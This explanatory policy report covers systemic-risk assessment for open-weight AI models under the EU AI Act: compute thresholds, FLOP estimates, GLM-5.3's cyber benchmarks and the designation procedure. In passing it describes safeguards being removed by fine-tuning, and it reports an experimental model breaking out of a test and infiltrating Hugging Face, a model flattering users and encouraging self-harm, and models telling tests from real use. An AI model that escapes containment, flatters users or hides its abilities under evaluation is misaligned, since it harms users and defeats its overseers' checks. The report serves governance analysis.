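# Assessing systemic risk before an AI model's weights are irreversibly released

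## Why published weights cannot be taken back

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has put its weights on the internet for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and many others have published models this way. Nobody can collect the copies afterwards. Assessing whether a model could cause large-scale harm, which European law calls a systemic risk, therefore has its full effect only if a developer or regulator does it before publication.

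### How a model gets its weights

A language model, the kind that answers questions and writes code, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the outcome on. Large models have billions of weights, which start out random. Take the unfinished sentence "To bake bread, mix the yeast with warm". An untrained model gives "water" no better odds than "gravel". In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a program feeds the model a vast number of such fragments, compares each guess with the word that really came next, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the guess less wrong:

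new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

After enough repetitions, the model finishes the sentence sensibly and has also learned a good deal about yeast, ovens and chemistry. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

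At this point the model only continues text. If asked how to bake bread, it may reply with three more questions about bread, because web pages often list questions together. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful by training it on good answers, rewarding the replies people prefer, and teaching it to refuse some requests, such as how to poison food. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks. Other people can also fine-tune the finished model later, as a bakery chain might do with its own recipes and customer letters.

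All of these stages adjust the same numbers in much the same way. The model's refusal to discuss poison is a pattern in the weights, and nothing protects it from further training, so a person who has the weights can remove it by training the model on examples in which it answers. The publisher has already paid for pre-training, so the downloader pays only for customisation. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in its 2024 report on open weights that customisation takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than pre-training.

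### What the developer gives up

The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers. Customers send a request through a website, an app or an API (a channel through which one program calls another) and receive only the answer. With an open-weight model, customers download the weights and need nothing further from the developer. Many people call such models open-source, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this usually overstates their openness, because developers tend to keep the training data and much of the code private. The withheld data and code hardly matter for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and repurpose the model.

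The developer of a closed model has a set of controls because it runs the service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer loses most of them when it publishes the weights.

| Control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Sit between user and model on the developer's servers | Users can leave them out |
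| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing of private use |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer decides who gets in | Nobody needs an account |
| Labels on AI-made content | The service can add them to every output | Users can run the model without them |
| Updates | One change reaches every user | A fix reaches only those who install it |
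| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Downloads can stop, but existing copies go on working |
| Refusals learned in training | Users cannot reach the weights that hold them | They travel with the weights until someone trains them away |

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the request before the main model does or the answer before the user does. A developer can publish one along with the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) recommends such tools against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but notes that anyone can trivially disable them. The developer also can't monitor use or ban users, because the model runs on a private or rented machine, possibly offline, where the developer has no access to logs and doesn't control any accounts.

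Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show why a closed model is easier to correct or withdraw than one whose weights are published. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. That summer, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of the model a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could only have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch.

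The EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines withdrawal as keeping an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as getting the system returned, taking it out of service or disabling it. These definitions concern finished systems, but they fit weights well enough. A developer can still withdraw published weights by closing the download page, which the UK AI Security Institute expects to slow their spread. The developer cannot recall them, because people who hold a copy can post it on another site, called a mirror, or hand it over directly. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. NTIA observes that BitTorrent's designers built it to escape control by any single party.

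The largest models are somewhat easier to control after release because they need powerful hardware, usually in commercial data centres, where legal orders are easier to enforce than on a laptop. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore attributes the risk of harmful modification at the frontier mainly to well-resourced groups. But it also describes how the risk can spread when a professional team strips the safeguards and uploads the altered version, which ordinary users then download. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and the first can appear soon after a release. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so the bakery chain could do this without noticing.

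Licence terms still formally apply after a model's weights are published, but they may not prevent prohibited uses. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

Keeping a model's weights private does not make it safe. Users write prompts that get closed models to give forbidden answers, which is called jailbreaking, and some developers sell fine-tuning services that customers can abuse. But a developer who discovers abuse of a closed model can still respond to it, and can publish the weights later if the worry proves unfounded. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot take them back. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, has signatories protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish or securely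 delete them, after which theft is no longer possible.

### Systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced ones. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, security, or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which is roughly the businesses and developers who build on a model and pass their products on.

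The definition fits open weights, although it does not mention them. It covers foreseeable harm, so a regulator need not wait for damage. Open weights are meant to spread along the value chain, and a flaw in a popular model spreads with it. The best open-weight models are also close to the most advanced closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the UK institute's estimate that they are four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" differently, to mean the effects of widespread AI use, such as disruption of the labour market, and classes weapons and hacking under malicious use.

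In practice assessors keep returning to four areas of harm. Signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess them, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) used the Code's list as a yardstick for the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The framework by Tse and colleagues, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, draws its "red lines" in the same places:

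- Cyberattack: a model finds weaknesses in software and writes the code to exploit them. In one competition that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
- Chemical and biological weapons: a model guides people through steps they could not manage alone. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices. The Code adds radiological and nuclear weapons.
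- Harmful manipulation: a model shifts the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people without their full awareness, for instance through floods of unlabelled fake text and video.
- Loss of control: AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it.

Openness does not affect all four risks equally. Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the risk of loss of control more than closed release does, and they leave it out of their list of risks that openness amplifies. On present evidence, the case for caution about publishing weights is mostly about misuse.

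### What open weights are good for

Permanence also helps researchers. The provider of a closed model can change it without notice, and nobody can then repeat a study done on the old version. Published weights stay the same, and *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) uses only open-weight models for this reason. Access to the weights also makes some research possible. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, often requires them, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model, and testers can attack it with the tools a real adversary would have. But nobody can reproduce the training without the training data and code.

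People also benefit from having the model on their own machines. A hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential records to the developer. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it. NTIA cites Taiwan LLM, a model fine-tuned for a language and culture that the original training data covered poorly.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models for its investigation, but their safety restrictions kept them from analysing some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The incident shows that restrictions on closed models can hinder defenders responding to an attack, though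 a single case cannot settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists wider distribution of power and fewer single points of failure among the benefits of open weights. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, questions leaving the strongest systems with a few companies. He also doubts that restraint by American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users, who can get them elsewhere. This second point is much more persuasive when a similar model is already available than when the model would be the first of its kind.

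The monetary value of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had to infer it from open science and open-source software, where the estimates are large. The scientific and privacy benefits are better supported because they follow directly from how the technology works.

### Deciding on thin evidence

Testing takes time, and delay costs the public some of these benefits. Suppose tests hold a model back for *m* months, each worth *b* to the public. Let *p* be the chance that the published model would lead to serious harm, *q* the chance that the tests would reveal the danger, and *H* the harm that keeping a dangerous model private would avoid, less the benefits it would forgo. The delay is worth its price when

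*p* × *q* × *H* > *m* × *b*

*H* is usually smaller for a closed model, because the developer can cut the harm short, whereas harm from an open-weight model can continue for as long as somebody finds the copies useful. This favours testing first, but it doesn't determine how much testing to do, and nobody knows *p*, *q* or *H* well before release.

For *q*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. More models now distinguish test settings from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. With open weights, the assessor also has to judge every version of the model that others might make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to rigorously estimate the worst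 case among those versions. For *p*, most research examines models that are already out. NTIA concluded that such work provides a baseline but reveals little about the next model, and that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might emerge only after its release.

As of mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they warned against treating this as proof of safety. The record is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence and concerns models weaker than today's. Policymakers who act early on so little evidence may impose ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting may leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

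Once a model's weights are published, outsiders can study how it works and may find faults its developer missed. But the developer can't watch how people use the published model and make changes in response, as it could with a closed one. It has to infer those uses from public copies, indirect signals and reports of harm.

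## Training compute as the first trigger

Nobody can test every new model thoroughly before release, so regulators need a quick way to pick out the ones worth testing. They start with training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to produce a model's weights. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the systemic-risk class unless the developer can show otherwise.

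### Why regulators start there

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training it, because it has to reserve the chips. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to keep monitoring it afterwards. A model's behaviour cannot be tested that early. The early estimate is useful for open-weight models because a regulator can ask about release plans months before the weights can be downloaded.

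Large training runs are also hard to conceal. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI, tracks data centre construction using satellite images and permits. The largest data centre it knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. But satellite images don't show which model is being trained inside, and some important models don't need a data centre that large. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

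More training compute has usually meant a more capable model. To test how close this link is, researchers at Epoch AI fitted curves relating benchmark scores to training compute for language models whose compute is known, then left out one model at a time and estimated its compute from its scores. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. The link is real but loose, which matters near a threshold. For Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

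### Estimating the total

For a language model, a short formula gives a good approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP. *N* is the number of weights (also called parameters) that the model uses on each token, which is a word or part of one, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more.

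The European Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, *N* should include only the active weights. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, follows this convention when it compares the compute of different models.

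DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 671 billion weights in all, 37 billion of them active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold. Someone who used all 671 billion weights in the formula would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model was far over the threshold.

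Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, is dense, so all 405 billion weights count. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is nearly four times the EU line.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours for the whole of V3's training. Its H800 chips have the same peak speed as the H100s in the European Commission's worked examples. If they also achieved the 50% of peak speed that the Commission assumes in those examples, the total is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about 1.5 times what the formula gives, probably in large part because the chips ran below 50%. Both estimates are below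 the threshold, but a model closer to it could fall on either side depending on the method, and the Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%.

Outsiders have to guess a model's training compute if its developer publishes neither set of numbers. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, assumed a power supply, a chip count and three months of training, and estimated roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The arithmetic is sound, but changing any of the assumptions would change the result a lot.

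### How many models cross the lines

The European Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold but not the American one. DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about thirty times its training compute to reach the American threshold.

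| Training compute | What it marks | Models above it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | A general-purpose model (EU) | At least 324 in May 2025 | – |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed high-impact capabilities (EU) | 33, and 22 uncertain cases | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | A frontier model (California, New York) | Grok-3, Grok 4 and probably Claude Opus 4 | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by the start of 2030 |

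The counts come from Epoch AI. The newest models on its list for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold date from mid-2025, so the true number must be higher by now. Many entries are also estimates. Epoch AI had solid details for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, but it labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4's, which it puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The forecast for 10²⁵ comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the one for 10²⁶ comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI expects 61 models above 10²⁶ by 2030 if spending on the largest computing clusters levels off, and 528 if it booms. The number grows quickly in every scenario because the compute used to train the leading models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training compute grows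 tenfold in about 17 months.

A fixed compute threshold therefore means something different each year. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models of the day, which the European Commission does not read as a fixed level, but the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays the same until someone changes it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate and was then at the frontier. A model trained today with the same compute and methods would be far behind the frontier.

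Open-weight models have mostly stayed below these compute thresholds. Almost half of the 81 large models in Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* had downloadable weights, but most of those took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This would be reassuring if training compute were a reliable guide to how dangerous a model is.

### Getting more out of less compute

Training compute is a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities than it used to be. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the EU's compute threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B is above it. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth as much compute, but scored higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (59.1 against 51.1), and on the broader test MMLU-Pro (75.9 against 73.3). These are the developers' own results, from models released five months apart.

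The same thing happened within one company, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Its 2024 model GLM-4 took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's list, which put it over the threshold. Two years later Z.ai published a much better model, GLM-5. The GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026) describes it as a mixture of experts with 40 billion active weights, trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Using the formula, the base model (the version before post-training) took an estimated 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold. The team found GLM-5 comparable, on average across eight benchmarks, to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two leading closed models of the time.

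More compute can also improve a model less than expected. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model by the standards of early 2025, disappointed many people. Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. This is only his opinion of what OpenAI thought, but it is consistent with the loose relationship Epoch AI measured between compute and capability.

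Distillation opens another gap in a compute trigger. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, and the new model gains some of the other's ability without repeating its training. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distilling from one of its R1 models. Meta used its 405-billion-weight Llama to improve the smaller models in the family during post-training. The 70-billion-weight model took a sixth of the large model's training compute and scored 46.7 on GPQA, not far below the large model's 51.1.

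The European Commission does not require a developer to count the compute used to train the teacher model. The developer must count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers if those answers are not public, including any it discards. If it generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But generating answers normally takes far less compute than training a frontier model. A developer could therefore train one enormous model, use it to teach several smaller ones and publish those, each with a total that leaves out the compute used to train the enormous model.

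Training compute also excludes the compute that users later need to run the model. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and they tend to do better when they can work for longer. For this reason, Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its scores. Z.ai tested its newest model, GLM-5.3, on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws. With the same weights, the model solved 105 tasks when it had two hours for each and 130 when it had six. The provider of a closed model can cap this time, but users of an open-weight model are limited only by the hardware they can pay for.

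### GLM-5.3 and post-training

Post-training used to take up very little of a model's training compute. DeepSeek used 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours for it, or about 0.2%. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, shows how much that has changed. It has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's announcement attributes every improvement to post-training: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3" (quoted by the IT company noze in *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

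Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports these scores among others:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many fields | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| CyberGym | Trigger a known bug in a real program | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known bug into control over the program | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | Exploit flaws in programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |
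| ExploitGym, six hours per task | The same | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |

General knowledge and bug-triggering scores improved by seven or eight points, while the exploitation scores more than doubled. ExploitBench uses 41 bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each bug has 16 steps, starting with a simple crash and progressing towards the ability to read and write memory that should be off limits. The score reflects how many of these steps the model achieves.

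The numbers call for some caution because Z.ai ran the tests itself. Its card describes the ExploitBench settings for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so part of the gap might come from the setup. noze also notes that models often reach a step through a different bug from the one the task intended. Depending on the model, between 36% and 83% of successes used the intended bug. This is a problem for the benchmark, but an attacker can use any bug that works. Epoch AI's own comparison, in its *Data Insights* for October 2026, supports the general picture, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity.

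In the model card, Z.ai calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, much of this training would count towards the EU total. The guidelines include any computation that directly changes the weights, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. They also include the computation used to generate private training data. By the same logic, if a model tries a hacking exercise 100 times and learns from the ten attempts that worked, all 100 attempts should count, though the guidelines do not discuss this exact case.

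The developer also need not count the compute it spends on evaluations or on training reward models, which are separate models that score the answers. It can leave out failed experiments too, if it keeps nothing from them except what its staff learned.

Training compute carries over from one version of a model to the next. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as work on the same model, even if an earlier version is already on the market. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would therefore be stages of one model, and Z.ai would add the compute used for GLM-5.3 to the total for GLM-5.2. California's SB 53 likewise counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model. Compute used by unrelated people who download the weights does not count toward the original developer's total.

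Z.ai has not published enough information to tell whether GLM-5.3 crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. Its model card gives no figure for post-training or total compute, and the technical report it cites appeared six months before the model. If the base model took no more than the 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for GLM-5, later training would have to add at least 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the threshold, which is about as much as DeepSeek used for all of V3's training. That much post-training would have been extraordinary in 2024 and is less so now, but nobody outside the company can check whether GLM-5.3 received it.

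Even an exact figure for training compute would be a poor measure of the danger. Suppose Z.ai's post-training added a tenth to the model's total compute. On Epoch AI's curves, that increase would be far too small to notice, yet the exploitation scores doubled. Total compute includes every operation equally, so an hour of training on poetry adds as much as an hour of training on browser exploits.

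### A filter for closer study

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but still considers it the most suitable starting point for now. On this view, the threshold only separates models that need a closer look from those that probably don't, and the closer look measures the risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact.

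This is a good answer to the complaint that the compute threshold catches harmless models, because their developers only have to do some paperwork and testing, and the closer look can correct the mistake. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them closely unless something else prompts it. Once a model's weights are public, a late designation changes what the developer must do next but does not remove the copies already downloaded. DeepSeek-V3, and quite possibly GLM-5.3, used too little training compute to trigger a closer look.

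The EU expected the threshold to become outdated, so Article 51 has the Commission amend it when necessary, and supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators, as algorithms and hardware improve. In 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Out-Law (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*) that a large number of models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute.

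These two developments are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. Raising it would spare developers whose models are no longer remarkable, and Epoch AI expects that any regulator who relies on compute will have to either do this or deal with a great many models. But a higher threshold would miss more of the efficient models. Lowering it to 3 × 10²⁴ would catch DeepSeek-V3, along with the 70-billion-weight Llama, Qwen-2.5 72B and many other models that are now ordinary.

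A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the assessment workload steady. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, only 11 models in 2030 exceed a tenth of the largest run's compute. But a tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that would exclude even Llama 3.1 405B. A relative threshold may suit a regulator who worries mainly about the largest closed models, but it widens the gap in coverage for open-weight models.

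Adding capability benchmarks, as Regnier suggested, is more promising, because they measure what the model can do however it learned to do it. But they come later, since a model has to exist before anyone can test it. The test settings also need to be fixed in advance, because a developer that chose its own could influence whether its model crossed the threshold. noze notes that the same model succeeded on CyberGym 3% of the time when given the least information about the bug and 17% when given the most.

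The timing would also have to change. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so a benchmark could have served as a trigger only between the end of post-training and that date. An ExploitBench result from GLM-5.2 would have been out of date, at less than half of GLM-5.3's score. To catch this kind of jump, regulators would need new scores after each substantial round of post-training, even when the base model has not changed.

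## How the law designates a systemic-risk model

Under the EU AI Act, a model enters the systemic-risk class as soon as it meets the legal condition, and the developer's extra duties begin then. For a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, those duties therefore begin without a formal decision from the European Commission. The Commission issues such a decision, called a designation, only for models that it places in the class itself. The same procedure applies to open-weight and closed models, but several of its steps achieve much less once the weights are public.

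### Two ways into the class

Under Article 51, the first way a model can qualify as a systemic-risk model is by having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if the model is above the compute threshold. When the European Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, it had not added any benchmarks to this test. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that compute was then the only measurement that required developers to report a new model.

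The second way in is a Commission decision that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently met for the first time when the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) came out in late July. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

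- the number of weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks and the tools the model can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
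- the number of registered end-users

This route exists for models like DeepSeek-V3, which are more capable than their compute suggests. But the last two criteria suit models offered through an app or API better than models people download. A company that runs published weights on its own machines may never register with the developer. Download counts don't reliably measure use either, because one company can download a model many times, or download it once and serve a million customers.

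Annex XIII doesn't mention whether a model's weights are open. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk, but a recital can only guide interpretation and creates no duty. The Commission can update the Annex, and adding the planned form of release as a criterion would be an easy improvement.

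### Notice, objection and reassessment

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure as it stood in July 2026. A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after its model meets the requirement or it learns that the model will. In the notice, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains the estimate.

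Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and plans to publish the weights in October. Its notice is due by 15 March, more than six months before anyone can download the model. The Commission gets much less warning if a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP late in post-training. A developer might realise that one more round of reinforcement learning will take the total over 10²⁵ FLOP, then publish the weights ten days later, before the two-week deadline. The Commission could still complain that the developer did not report "without delay", but the weights would already be public.

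The developer may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission expects it to support this argument with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission does not accept safeguards such as filters and refusal training as grounds for exempting a model from the systemic-risk class, because they count as ways of managing a systemic risk. This rule is sensible for open weights, since a downloader can remove these safeguards.

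Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must let the developer see a draft decision and respond. The duties continue to apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

If a developer fails to report a model that meets the condition, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer. The systemic-risk duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition. Under an Annex XIII designation, however, the duties start only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. If that happens after publication, the developer had no systemic-risk duties when it released the weights, which is when they would have been most useful.

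A developer can request a reassessment six months after an Annex XIII designation, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must give new, detailed reasons. Advances in other models might count as such a reason, since the Commission expects the standard for "the most advanced models" to rise over time. An open-weight model could therefore lose its systemic-risk designation even though its copies remain just as capable.

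### What open release changes

The Act exempts developers of most open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the models. Those outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. All these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because nobody can tell from the downloaded weights what texts a model was trained on.

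To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, and must also publish information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but rejects licences that allow only research or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require such an agreement above 700 million monthly users, so they would not qualify.

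A model that poses a systemic risk loses all of these exemptions. Legislators exempted open models because they help research and growth, and because publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Neither reason has much to do with whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. A Chinese laboratory that publishes a small model does not need a European representative, but it does if the model is classed as a systemic risk.

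*Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that early notice helps the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate releases and talk to developers in time. The recital calls the information "especially important" for planned open-source releases, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

But the Commission's guidelines on what the notice should cover mention only the compute figure and the method behind it, not whether or when the developer intends to publish the weights. The AI Office can ask about this in the informal talks it encourages during training, but adding a line to the form would be more reliable.

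### The duties before and after publication

Developers of systemic-risk models have the ordinary duties of Articles 53 and 54 and four more under Article 55. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises these four duties as evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing; assessing and mitigating the risks; reporting serious incidents; and protecting the model against theft and misuse. Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking the model to find out what it can be made to do.

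| Duty | What the developer can still do once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | All of it |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | All of it, with outsiders able to repeat the tests, but bad results cannot bring back the copies |
| Assessing systemic risk | Most of it, though the developer has to infer how people use the model |
| Mitigating systemic risk | Publish a safer version, warn users, help defenders or close the download page |
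| Reporting serious incidents | Report those it hears about, without logs of private use |
| Cybersecurity | Protect its own servers and unreleased models; the published weights are no longer secret |

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still keep its documentation up to date, but it has much less ability to mitigate the model's risks. The Act nevertheless expects developers to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, and the European Commission suggests doing so more thoroughly before key decisions. Publishing the weights is surely one of those decisions, and a developer that left its testing until afterwards would struggle to show that it had complied.

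If an intruder copies a closed model's weights, the AI Office considers this a serious incident that the developer must report. Publishing the same weights is not an incident, although an attacker ends up with the same file. This legal difference makes sense only if the developer properly assessed the danger before choosing to publish.

### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

The Act puts these duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and first offers it on the EU market. Uploading the weights to somebody else's website counts as offering the model, even if the download is free. When other people alter the weights, a regulator has to decide whether they have become providers too.

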